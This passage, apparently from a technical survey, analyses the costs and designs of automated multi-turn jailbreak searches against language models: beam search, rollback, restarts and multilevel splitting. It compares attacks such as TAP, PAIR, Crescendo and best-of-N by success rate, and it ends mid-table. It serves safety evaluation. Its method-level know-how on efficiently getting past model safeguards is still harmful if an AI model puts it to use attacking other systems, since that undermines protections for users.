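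A chat model receives the whole conversation with each request, so late turns cost more than early ones. Suppose each message has 200 tokens, each reply has 800, and there is no system prompt. At turn *t*, the target reads

1,000 × (t − 1) + 200 tokens

The input is 200 tokens at the first turn, 11,200 at the twelfth and 68,400 over the whole conversation. Eight restarts therefore use 547,200 input tokens. The beam search uses the same number because it also makes eight calls at every turn.

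With rollback, the same number of calls can use more tokens. Suppose a search plays one twelve-turn conversation, then returns to the end of turn 6 fourteen times and replays the last six turns each time. It also makes 96 calls, but most of them come late in the conversation, so the target processes 799,200 tokens, 46% more than with restarts.

The judge also reads the conversations. If it reads each of the beam search's 96 conversations three times, as in Jao and Lampinen's design, it reads about 1.87 million tokens, more than three times as many as the target. Judging eight finished conversations once each takes 96,000 tokens. Some models also generate reasoning that the tester never receives but still pays for. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) includes these hidden tokens by taking its totals from the provider's usage statistics.

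### Reusing the shared history

Model servers can avoid most of this rereading through prefix caching. For each token, a model computes intermediate results that it needs for later tokens. *SARP* (2026) explains that these results depend only on that token and the text before it, so the server can store them and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. *Saffron-1* (2025) applies this to tree search, storing each shared stretch of text once for all the branches that contain it.

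With perfect reuse, each call in the example processes only 1,000 new tokens, 200 in the message and 800 in the reply. The restarts, the beam search and the rollback search then each process 96,000 tokens, so the 46% difference disappears. Branching has no advantage over restarts here because a restarted conversation also reuses its history at every turn.

Prices reflect only part of this saving. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to read it back, or less on some newer models. If each request reads back everything in the previous request and stores the rest, caching at the one-tenth rate cuts the input cost of the eight restarts by 71%. Input for the rollback search then costs 20% more than input for the restarts, compared with 46% more without caching.

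These savings depend on returning to a conversation before its stored results expire. A beam search continues its branches immediately, but Monte Carlo search may return to a node long after last using it. Text can instead be stored for an hour, at twice the normal input price.

Caching also reduces time and cost by different amounts. In 2024, Anthropic reported that caching cut the wait for the first token by 75% and the cost by 53% in a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt. Caching doesn't make the target's replies cheaper to generate.

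### Beams run in parallel

Suppose one turn takes ten seconds, including the attacker's message, the target's reply and the judge's score. Eight restarts running in parallel can finish twelve turns each in two minutes. A beam search of the same depth also takes about two minutes, because it can extend all its branches at once. In practice it is slightly slower, because it has to wait for the slowest reply before ranking the branches.

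Monte Carlo search uses the results of earlier simulations to choose each starting point. Running eight full simulations one after another would take 16 minutes for the same 96 target calls. Jao and Lampinen give the longer running time as a reason to prefer beam search, along with beam search's predictable resource use. A tester can start several Monte Carlo simulations at once, but the search then has to choose each starting point without the results of the others.

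The delay matters less in a large test. With 100 goals, a tester can run 100 Monte Carlo searches in parallel, and the total time may depend mainly on the provider's limit on requests per minute. Sending requests in batches is slower but can be cheaper, and Anthropic says its batch discount combines with its caching discount. A twelve-turn beam search would need at least twelve batches in sequence, while eight sequential simulations could need 96.

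### Averages that leave out failures

A search that stops at its first success usually uses much less than its full budget, so comparing its average usage with another method's full budget is misleading. The comparison between Tempest and GOAT had this problem, and letting GOAT stop early more than halved its usage on GPT-4. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), a run typically cost $0.30 to $0.50 when it succeeded early and $0.80 to $1.20 when it used all 20 attempts. A method with the same settings therefore costs more against a resistant target.

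Leaving failed searches out of an average can reverse a comparison. Suppose two methods may each use up to 50 target calls per goal. Method A succeeds on 10 of 100 goals, using two calls for each success, while Method B succeeds on 90, using 20 calls for each.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean calls, successful searches only | 2 | 20 |
| Mean calls, all searches | 45.2 | 23 |
| Total calls divided by number of successes | 452 | 25.6 |

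Method A appears to use a tenth as many calls if only successes count, but it uses nearly twice as many overall. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries "per successful jailbreak" for its method and 26.4 for TAP. That phrase could refer to either the first or the last row of the table, and the two can differ greatly when many searches fail.

He and colleagues avoid this by counting every failed search as having used its full budget. They also report the success rate at every budget up to 100 calls, because the ranking of methods can change with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N, which sends random variations of one prompt and uses no attacker model. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96% to 91.5%.

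### Nodes are not calls

Young's saved conversations contain 7,247 target replies, but the searches made 31,208 target calls. The saved conversations leave out most of the pruned branches, so counting only the saved turns would miss about three-quarters of the target calls and all the attacker and judge calls.

Limits on nodes can be just as misleading. One node in DAMON can hold several turns, and a search that samples three replies at each node makes 150 target calls with a limit of 50 nodes. He and colleagues count every reply separately, even if the provider returns several in one batch, and they include refusals, blocked replies and warm-up calls.

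### Fifty interactions against ten

Zhang and colleagues used MT-JailBench to measure how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. The framework limits the number of *interactions*, each consisting of one exchange with the target and the steps around it.

The comparison covered five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 interactions and followed each attack's original design, including restarts and multiple strategies where the attack used them. The smaller budget allowed ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both limited conversations to five turns. The table gives the success rates.

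| Attack | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, up to 10 | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-4o, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 64.8% | 30.8% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Chain of Attack lost 35 points on GPT-5, while Crescendo barely changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to how the attacks use extra interactions. Chain of Attack keeps going back to earlier turns, X-Teaming restarts with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker with a new line of questions. Crescendo follows one conversation and retries a turn only when the target refuses.

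Despite its result, Crescendo might benefit from a larger budget. Its conversation ends after five turns, however many interactions remain, so it may have used few of its 50. A tester could use the rest for new conversations, which Zhang and colleagues try in a separate experiment.

ActorBreaker's result suggests how much repeated attempts add. The larger budget allowed it five lines of questions instead of one. If each line had an independent 15.1% chance of success on every request, five would succeed on

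1 − 0.849⁵ = 56%

of requests, but the actual rate was 35.2%, probably because some requests are much harder than others. The limit of 50 interactions may also have cut some attempts short.

The experiment changes several limits at once, so it can't separate the effects of restarts, retries and the total number of interactions. The limits may also miss some calls to the target. After each turn, Chain of Attack makes an extra call to get a reply from the target without the earlier conversation, then compares it with the target's actual reply. Foot-in-the-Door has a refusal check that contacts the target outside the framework, and Zhang and colleagues describe removing it only for a later experiment. These two attacks did best on GPT-5 with the smaller budget, but they also used more permissive judges than the others, so each attack's change between budgets is more informative than its rank.

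In the later experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's components one at a time, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 interactions. Changing the component that writes messages had the largest effect, while changing flow control or the component that rewrites failed messages had moderate effects. But they had simplified flow control by replacing Chain of Attack's backtracking with retries. None of the options maintained several branches at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about tree search.

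### Reading many searches from one tree

Testing every combination of width and depth separately would take many calls. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) estimates the success of many searches from one large tree. Its system, ProbeGen, looks for inputs that make two programs behave differently. A language model writes some inputs, runs both programs and uses the results to write the next inputs. Sampling several inputs at each step turns this process into a tree.

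They sampled up to five children per node to a depth of five, then worked backwards from the deepest nodes. A node that finds a difference has a success probability of 1, and a deepest node that doesn't has 0. For any other node, if a search tries k children, the estimate is

σ(node) = average over every set of k children of [1 − ∏(1 − σ(child))]

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the chosen children leads to a success. Suppose a node has five children and exactly one succeeds. A search that tries two of them can choose ten pairs, four of which include the success, so σ is 0.4. If this node is one of five openings and the other four never lead to a success, a search that tries two openings and two children of each succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

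The value of k can differ at each depth. Setting it to three at the first step and one afterwards gives the success rate of three independent restarts. Researchers can therefore use the same tree to compare restarts with branching without new model calls.

Allamanis and Yin built trees for 600 programs and kept the 449 programs for which at least one node found a difference. Independent restarts did about as well as branching equally at every depth. A search that branched widely at first and less at each later step reached 90% success with about a quarter of the calls that equal branching needed. For later experiments they chose three first attempts, two continuations of each, and then one continuation of each at the next two steps, which takes at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls. These results come from one model, Gemini Flash 2.0, and from programs, where running the code gives immediate feedback.

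Using the estimator for red-teaming with a full tree of five candidates per branch and five turns would require 3,905 target calls for a single goal, about an eighth as many as Young's entire study. A smaller, uneven tree, with eight openings and then two candidates per branch at each of the next five turns, would be more practical. It would take 504 target calls and allow a comparison with up to eight restarts.

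The attacker would also have to write each candidate without using what it learned in other branches, because the formula treats candidates as independent samples. That rules out Tempest's shared lessons and the memory of Petri's auditor. A judge would have to score every reply reliably. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a tree of 504 replies would contain about five false failures, enough to make a useless search look successful. A tester would need to check each apparent failure before calculating anything.

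The formula also can't estimate pruning by score, because a beam search decides which nodes to keep by comparing scores across branches. A tester could instead store every score and replay a beam search on the saved tree, deleting the nodes that the beam would have pruned. To test Value Probes this way, the tester would also have to save the target's activations. Replays would make no target calls, so the tester could compare random pruning, a judge, a probe and independent restarts on the same saved conversations. Goals with no failure in the tree should stay in the average, because leaving them out, as Allamanis and Yin did, raises every method's success rate.

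## When should branching beat starting again?

A simple probability model shows how much branching can gain, and how it can do worse than restarts. Suppose a target fails only after taking four steps in order. It might agree not to correct small slips, let a wrong date pass, repeat a wrong place name and state that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each attempt at a step uses one call to the target, which takes the step with probability 0.2. A conversation that misses a step can't recover. The tester can make 80 target calls in total.

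### Four steps and 80 calls

A full conversation takes all four steps with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or once in 625 attempts. The budget allows 20 such conversations, so independent restarts find the failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0016)²⁰ = 3.2%

Now suppose the judge can tell after every reply whether the target took the step. The tester can then abandon a conversation at the first missed step, which shortens the average attempt to

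1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 1.248 calls

The same 80 calls pay for about 64 attempts, and the chance of success rises to

1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁶⁴ = 9.7%

The exact figure is 9.5%, because the budget can run out mid-attempt. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) gives an extreme example of the same idea, a program that finishes within one second in 1% of runs and otherwise runs forever. Stopping every run after one second and restarting gives an expected time of 100 seconds.

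A branching search can use the judge's perfect score differently. It tries 20 messages at the first step, keeps one conversation in which the target took the step, and tries 20 messages from there. At least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%, and the search needs this to happen four times:

(1 − 0.8²⁰)⁴ = 95.5%

The abandoned restarts used the same perfect score, so the increase from 9.7% to 95.5% comes entirely from keeping a good position. A restart must succeed four times in a row, while the branching search needs only one success in 20 tries at each step.

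Rollback, in which the tester retries each turn until the target takes the step and then moves on, does even better here. It fails only when fewer than four of the 80 calls succeed, which happens about once in 38,000 searches. The beam does worse because it makes all 20 attempts at a step even if the first one works.

With a useless score, the result reverses. If the search keeps one of the 20 conversations at random, that conversation has taken the required step only 20% of the time. The search has to make this choice correctly three times before the last step:

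0.2³ × (1 − 0.8²⁰) = 0.8%

That is a quarter of the success rate of full restarts, which need no score until the end.

### The path has to matter

Suppose instead that every reply has a 1% chance of being a failure, whatever came before. Any search that makes 80 calls then finds a failure with probability

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 55.2%

If the next reply is equally likely to fail from any position in any conversation, branching gains nothing, because no position is worth returning to. A tester who collects 80 replies is then as likely to find a failure with 20 four-turn conversations as with a beam search or 80 separate messages. The tester might as well send single messages, which use fewer input tokens.

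Branching also adds little when the path matters but is easy to follow. If the target took each of the four steps with probability 0.7, a full conversation would produce a failure 24% of the time, and 20 restarts would find at least one failure 99.6% of the time. Branching has a large advantage only when a complete path is rare relative to the budget but each step along it is fairly common.

### The score has to predict progress

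When the score is neither perfect nor useless, the search's chance of success depends on how often the surviving conversation has taken the required step. If that probability is *s* at each of the first three steps, the search succeeds with probability s³ × (1 − 0.8²⁰).

| Chance that the survivor has taken the step | Chance that the search succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% (random choice) | 0.8% |
| 32% | 3.2% |
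| 50% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 50.6% |

In this model, the score only needs to raise *s* from 20% to 32% for branching to match full restarts. But the errors multiply along the path, so a score that is right 80% of the time still loses almost half of the searches, and a longer path would lose more.

A score can also be worse than useless if it favors the wrong branches. Suppose the target's replies on the real path all score 0 until the fourth step. In addition, 30% of openings draw a hedge that scores 0.4, and the target then hedges at every later turn without ever failing. A search that tries 20 openings and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose a hedge unless none of the 20 produced one, which has a probability of

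0.7²⁰ = 0.08%

The search therefore finds the failure less than once in 1,000 attempts. Full restarts find it 3.2% of the time, because they continue every opening to the end. Trying more openings makes the pruning error more likely. With five openings instead of 20, the search would avoid the hedge 17% of the time.

Late failures are plausible in practice. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 490 multi-turn scenarios, tests whether models can be helpful at each turn but fail at the final decision because they haven't reconciled the requirements that built up during the conversation. A learned forecast could identify such a conversation early, but only if its training data included enough late failures.

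### The survivors have to differ

One survivor is enough if the score is perfect, but otherwise keeping several conversations with different histories limits the damage from a bad choice. In the four-step model with random pruning, keeping four survivors with five candidates each raises the success rate from 0.8% with one survivor to 2.0%. Keeping 20 survivors with one candidate each is the same as running 20 full restarts and succeeds 3.2% of the time.

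All three versions find an average of 0.032 failures per search, but the failures are distributed differently. With one random survivor, most searches find nothing, but a successful search finds about four failures because all 20 final candidates share the same good history. The extra failures don't help a tester who only wants to know whether one exists.

The candidates also have to differ from one another. If the attacker's 20 messages were so similar that they amounted to only five independent tries, the perfect-score search would succeed with probability (1 − 0.8⁵)⁴ = 20% instead of 95.5%.

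In *"Go With the Winners" Algorithms*, Aldous and Vazirani (1994) analysed a search that sends many particles down a tree at random and moves any that reach a dead end to the positions of those that haven't. Its running time grows polynomially with the tree's depth and κ, a measure of imbalance, whereas independent restarts take exponentially long in the worst case.

The imbalance κ compares the prospects of nodes at the same level. If *a* is a node's chance of leading to a given deeper level, then for each pair of levels

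κ = (mean of a²) / (mean of a)²

and the tree's κ is the highest such value. The means weight each node by how often a random particle reaches it. When all nodes at a level have equal prospects, the ratio is 1. If only one in 1,000 can lead deeper, it is 1,000. Aldous and Vazirani also proved that any method with a constant chance of success needs a running time of at least κ times the depth in the worst case. Branching therefore can't make up for a tree in which the promising nodes are very rare and look like all the others.

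One advantage of their search over beam search is that it moves only particles that have definitely reached a dead end. But in *Go With the Winners*, Saha found trees on which adding particles makes the search less likely to succeed. One such tree has a rarely visited branch where particles survive easily but can't reach the deepest level. A small population often misses this branch and has a constant chance of reaching the bottom through the harder one. A very large population almost always sends some particles into the easy branch, and their copies take over the population. The hedging conversations in the example above trap a beam search in the same way.

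One remedy is to keep some branches for reasons other than a high score. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) ranks states by uncertainty as well as reward when choosing which to copy. A red-teaming search could similarly reserve a few places for unusual or randomly chosen conversations, though this would leave fewer calls for the highest-scoring branches.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

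*Multilevel splitting* uses the same copying and pruning to estimate how often a rare event happens. The method dates from 1951. It sets a series of thresholds B₁, B₂, … that a process must pass on its way to the rare event B, and writes the probability as a product:

P(B) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × … × P(B | B_M)

Each factor is the chance of passing a threshold after passing the previous one. In the four-step model, all four factors are 0.2. A tester can estimate a probability of 0.2 from a few dozen attempts, but would usually need thousands of conversations to measure their product, 0.0016, directly.

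*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) analyses a version in which every process that passes a threshold splits into a fixed number of copies, and those that miss it stop. It recommends giving every threshold the same probability of being passed and setting the number of copies to the inverse of that probability, so a probability of 0.2 means five copies. If the tester starts 20 conversations, about four take the first step and are copied to make 20 again, and so on. The search makes 80 target calls on average.

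Each of the 20 conversations could have grown into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 by the last step, so the estimate is

number of failures / (20 × 125)

If four conversations end in failure, the estimate is 4 / 2,500 = 0.0016. If only three do, it is 0.0012. Lagnoux and Lezaud's variance formula gives a typical error of about 89% of the true value for one such search, compared with about 560% for 20 full restarts. Restarting would take about 780 full conversations, or 3,120 target calls, to match the precision of splitting.

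The splitting search finds at least one failure 83% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the search that always tries 20 candidates per step. The splitting search's population can die out by chance or grow larger than necessary, so it isn't ideal when the only goal is to find a failure.

### What makes the estimate valid

Dean and Dupuis (2007) set out the conditions in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*. After a split, the copies must develop independently and follow the same probabilities as the original process. Each copy also carries a weight, and the copies' weights must add up, on average, to the original's weight. With five copies, each gets a fifth of the original's weight, so a failure at the end of the four-step path has a weight of 1/125. Counting it as a whole failure would overstate the frequency 125-fold.

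As with Allamanis and Yin's estimator, the attacker therefore can't use lessons from other branches. Such lessons may help a search find failures, but they change the process whose failure rate the tester wants to measure.

The number of copies must also suit the thresholds. If the target took each step with probability 0.5 and the tester still made five copies, the number of conversations would grow 2.5-fold at every step. Dean and Dupuis consider such exponential growth the most serious risk of a badly designed splitting method.

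Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the thresholds during the search. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that first runs every path to the end and ranks the paths by the highest score each reached. It replaces each of the lowest-ranked paths with a copy of a better one, cut at about the point where the better path passed the replaced path's highest score, and generates a new continuation from there. In red-teaming, this would mean rolling a finished conversation back to the turn where it first passed the worst conversation's highest score, and continuing from that turn.

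Bréhier and colleagues prove that adaptive multilevel splitting, if implemented correctly, is unbiased, meaning that its average estimate over many runs equals the true probability, whatever score it uses to rank paths. The implementation must handle tied scores carefully, and ties are common when a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10.

An unbiased estimate can still be misleading in a single run. For example, in the four-step model with random pruning and one survivor, the share of the last 20 candidates that fail averages exactly 0.0016, the true rate. But more than 99% of searches give an estimate of zero, and the rest give about 20%, more than 100 times the true rate. Bréhier and colleagues describe a similar problem in their experiments, which they call apparent bias: estimates from different scoring functions seem inconsistent until the researcher has run the method enough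 times. A tester should therefore repeat the whole search and check how much the estimates vary.

An adaptive search could continue forever if the failure it is looking for doesn't exist. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies splitting to image classifiers and stops the search when the running estimate of the failure's probability falls below a chosen limit. The estimate can only fall as the search adds thresholds, so continuing would not bring it back above the limit. The result is evidence that the failure is rarer than the limit, but it doesn't prove that the failure is impossible.

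### A peak score is not a failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from failure probability estimation in the testing of systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. Falsification looks for any example of a failure, while failure probability estimation measures how often failures happen. A beam search that reports a peak score is a form of falsification.

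In the four-step model, the perfect-score search finds a failure 95.5% of the time, but the target fails in only 0.16% of the attacker's ordinary conversations. A target that failed in half of those conversations could produce the same peak score. The share of bad replies in the beam's tree doesn't measure how often the target fails either, because the beam always continues the best branches and doesn't weight them to correct for this.

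A search may also find only a few kinds of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe. In beam search, the descendants of one high-scoring branch can fill every place in the beam, and the tester may get many versions of one failure.

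Knowing only that a failure exists becomes less informative as sampling budgets grow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token, but 74% drew at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request. At that budget, most requests produced a failure, so the useful difference between them was how often each one did.

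Angell and colleagues estimated these frequencies by importance sampling, an alternative to splitting. They altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the altered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments cover single replies, and extending them to conversations would require a simulated user.

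A valid splitting estimate gives the failure rate in conversations with the attacker, and most users don't behave like one. If one user in 1,000 behaved like the attacker in the four-step model and nobody else triggered the failure, it would occur in about one conversation in 625,000. Angell and colleagues found that even rewriting a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

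### From a single token to a conversation

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested splitting on language models, but on a much simpler event than a failed conversation. They estimated how often a random input would make one chosen token the model's most probable next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions of independently drawn tokens. The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution.

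The GA-AMLS method applies splitting to the 512 activations from which the model computes its next token, rather than to texts. It scores each set of activations by the gap between the chosen token's logit (the number that determines its probability) and the highest logit of any other token. At each threshold, it discards the low-scoring sets, copies the others and changes the copies slightly.

Methods that searched for actual input texts often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. GA-AMLS largely avoided this problem. Its main competitor, an earlier method called QLD, also works on activations but tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model, when the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD did better when the measure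 penalised underestimates heavily.

These results provide little evidence about splitting whole conversations. The models didn't generate multi-turn replies, and the score was calculated exactly rather than assigned by a judge. GA-AMLS can also produce activations that no real text would cause. Parulekar and Liu note that they didn't test failures that develop over several steps, and that larger models might behave differently.

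*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to red-teaming. It applies subset simulation, a relative of splitting, to recorded PAIR attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, covering 2,016 requests with 20 attack turns each. The method ranks replies by the activations of a judge model, then estimates how often a jailbreak occurs at a given turn. Its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

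The method also needs labelled jailbreaks to correct its estimates, and those labels could give the jailbreak rate directly. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from the PAIR data to another type of attack, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they refitted the correction with labels from the new attack. The search doesn't branch live conversations either, and in PAIR's original design the 20 attack turns wouldn't form one conversation.

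## What happens when restarts get the same budget?

In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, repeated attempts got roughly the same budget as a more elaborate search and often did as well or better. But most of these experiments used single messages instead of conversations, and none made conditions fully equal for the two methods.

### Conversations against repeated single messages

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025) finds that multi-turn attacks are roughly equal to single-turn attacks sent many times, once the comparison accounts for what the attacker learns from refusals.

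This bears indirectly on branching, because if a conversation helps only by giving the attacker more attempts, no position in it is worth returning to. However, even if multi-turn attacks and resampling have the same average success rate, they may succeed on different goals, and multi-turn attacks could still find path-dependent failures on some of them.

The number of attempts also complicates other evidence for conversations. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), a trained attacker's success rate rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth. The paper takes this as a sign that the attacker adapts to the target as the conversation goes on. But if every goal were equally hard, four independent first messages would succeed on

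1 − (1 − 0.261)⁴ = 70%

of goals. Some goals are harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, and it could fall on either side of 60%.

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations beat single messages when each got one attempt, and that longer conversations did better. But a six-turn conversation uses six times as many target calls as a single message. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares them more fairly by giving single-message attacks about as many target calls as a conversation. PAIR, for example, gets five tries when conversations can run up to five turns.

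*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one attacker to use up to three turns and another to use a single turn with a larger token budget. On the hardest tasks, the best success rate during training was 77.4% for the multi-turn attacker and 73.1% for the single-turn one. The extra turns added little, but a failure that builds up slowly has little time to develop in three turns.

### Independent sampling against PAIR and TAP

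The strongest result for restarts comes from *Red-TTT*, whose method keeps training the attacker during the attack. Its baselines include PAIR, TAP and independent sampling, each with 120 attacker generations per request. The test covered 200 HarmBench requests, four targets and three attackers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table averages the success rates over the three attackers.

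| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% |

Independent sampling scored highest in all 12 combinations of attacker and target. It averaged 55.9% overall, compared with 14.7% for TAP and 13.8% for PAIR. None of these methods uses multi-turn conversations, so the result applies to tree search over prompt rewrites, not over conversation turns.

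The size of the gap is suspicious. On Llama 3 8B, TAP did slightly worse with 120 generations than the attacker did with one. A search that counts any success among its attempts should rarely do worse than a single attempt. One possible reason is that PAIR and TAP gave the attacker different instructions. The scoring may also be responsible, because *Red-TTT* refers to judging the prompt each method finally delivers. If TAP delivered the prompt its own judge preferred, successes that this judge missed would not count.

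The final classifier also makes mistakes, and a method that can deliver any of 120 attempts gives it more chances to make one. *Red-TTT* used a separate Gemini model to re-score the results for the simplest attacker. Independent sampling's score fell from 27.5% to 3.5% on GPT-OSS 20B, below the 4.0% that TAP had scored under the original classifier. On the other three targets, it fell by much less and stayed well above TAP's original scores. The paper did not re-score PAIR or TAP, whose scores might also have fallen.

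He and colleagues report far higher success rates for TAP than *Red-TTT* does. With the same 7-billion-parameter attacker model, benchmark and target (GPT-OSS 20B), TAP succeeded on 58% of requests after 100 target calls, compared with between 2% and 9.5% in *Red-TTT*. Part of the gap may come from how the budget is counted. Because of TAP's topic filter, 120 attacker generations produce fewer than 120 target calls. On GPT-OSS 120B, He and colleagues counted about 60 attacker calls for at most 20 target calls, and at that rate 120 generations would produce about 40. But TAP averaged 59.6% across their five targets after only 30 target calls, so having fewer calls can't explain most of the difference. The two papers also use different judges.

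### The winner depends on the budget and the target

When He and colleagues gave TAP and best-of-N the same number of target calls on JailbreakBench, neither method consistently had the higher average success rate over the five targets.

| Target calls | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
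| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The averages combine targets with very different results. After 100 calls, TAP led by 87% to 57% on GPT-4o, while best-of-N led by 74% to 31% on GPT-OSS 120B. With 20 calls, TAP led on all three newer closed models, by 50% to 7% on GPT-5, 43% to 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results don't isolate the effect of branching, because best-of-N only makes random changes to the characters of a request, while TAP's attacker rewrites the whole message. TAP's lead on GPT-5 may show only that rewriting works better there than changing characters. Proper restarts would use TAP's attacker and filter but start each attempt from scratch.

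The kind of variation between restarts can matter more than the number of restarts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested two kinds against the same defended Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 queries each. Changing characters raised the success rate by 3.0 points, while the other kind raised it by 62.3 points. A search can therefore look much better or worse than restarts depending on which kind the researcher uses as the baseline.

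*JailbreakSkill* (2026) shows that separate attempts can outperform tree search on a small budget. With at most ten target calls, TAP was the best of four published attacks, succeeding on 54.6% of HarmBench requests and 70.9% of AdvBench requests. A planner that chose from 16 prepared approaches, tried them one at a time and stopped at the first success reached 68.1% and 72.0%. The planner had an advantage because its approaches were written before the test, while TAP's attacker had to develop its own.

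*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1 came at the first step. At that point the attacker has no replies to learn from and the search has no scores to prune by, so fresh first messages should find these failures equally well. Some of the later successes may have needed the feedback, but a different first message might have produced others.

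Two further studies compare repetition with refining a single prompt, using total computation as the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested nine models with both PAIR and independent draws from a set of fixed templates. The draws needed less computation to reach a 50% success rate on all nine, and PAIR never reached it on one. After ten attempts, the draws were ahead on four models, PAIR was ahead on three, and the two methods tied on two. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that attacks which sampled more replies from the target produced more harmful answers for the same computation than attacks which took only its most likely reply. Neither study tests tree search, but both suggest that a search should sometimes send the same message again before using more computation to write a better one.

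### Fifteen runs of one strategy

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues restarted whole conversations to test whether an attacker needs a planned pool of different strategies or can get enough variety from chance. One version of the attack used Crescendo's message writer, which follows a single fixed strategy, at a temperature of 1.2 so that its messages varied from run to run. The other used X-Teaming's message writer, which started each run with a different strategy from a prepared pool. Both used X-Teaming's rules for rewriting failed messages and for deciding when to continue or retry.

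Each version ran up to 15 times, skipping any request it had already succeeded on. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The planned pool improved more gradually and ended at about the same level.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the messages were across runs, with higher scores meaning less variety. With Llama 3 70B as the target, the first messages scored 0.756 for the planned pool and 0.784 for the fixed strategy. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. The planned strategies made the openings more varied, but the conversations then became more alike, perhaps because they all led to the same harmful request.

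A beam search might lose variety in the same way. Even if the search keeps all eight different openings, the conversations that follow may become similar, and planning different openings would then add less than it seems to.

The experiment gives each version the same number of runs, but the runs may differ in length and in how many retries they use. It also doesn't compare restarts with branching, since neither version maintains several conversations and prunes them. It is mainly useful here for choosing a baseline. A tester can build a strong set of restarts by running one good attacker repeatedly, without planning a new strategy for each run.

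### A tree that beats sampling inside one reply

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) found a clear advantage for tree search. Its system, Boa, searches for harmful replies to one fixed message, so it branches token by token within the target's reply and no attacker writes new messages.

Boa begins with ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible replies as follows.

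1. It takes the most promising unfinished reply from a queue.
2. It extends that reply with each next token that the target's settings allow, dropping any extension that has become too improbable.
3. It plays each extension forward in several ways and has a judge score the results.
4. It returns the extensions to the queue, ranked by their average scores.

Lin and colleagues compared Boa with ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens, and with a beam search that kept the most probable unfinished replies. They used 128 requests and limited Boa to ten minutes on each. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a harmful reply.

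| Target | Sampling | Beam search by probability | Boa |
|---|---|---|---|
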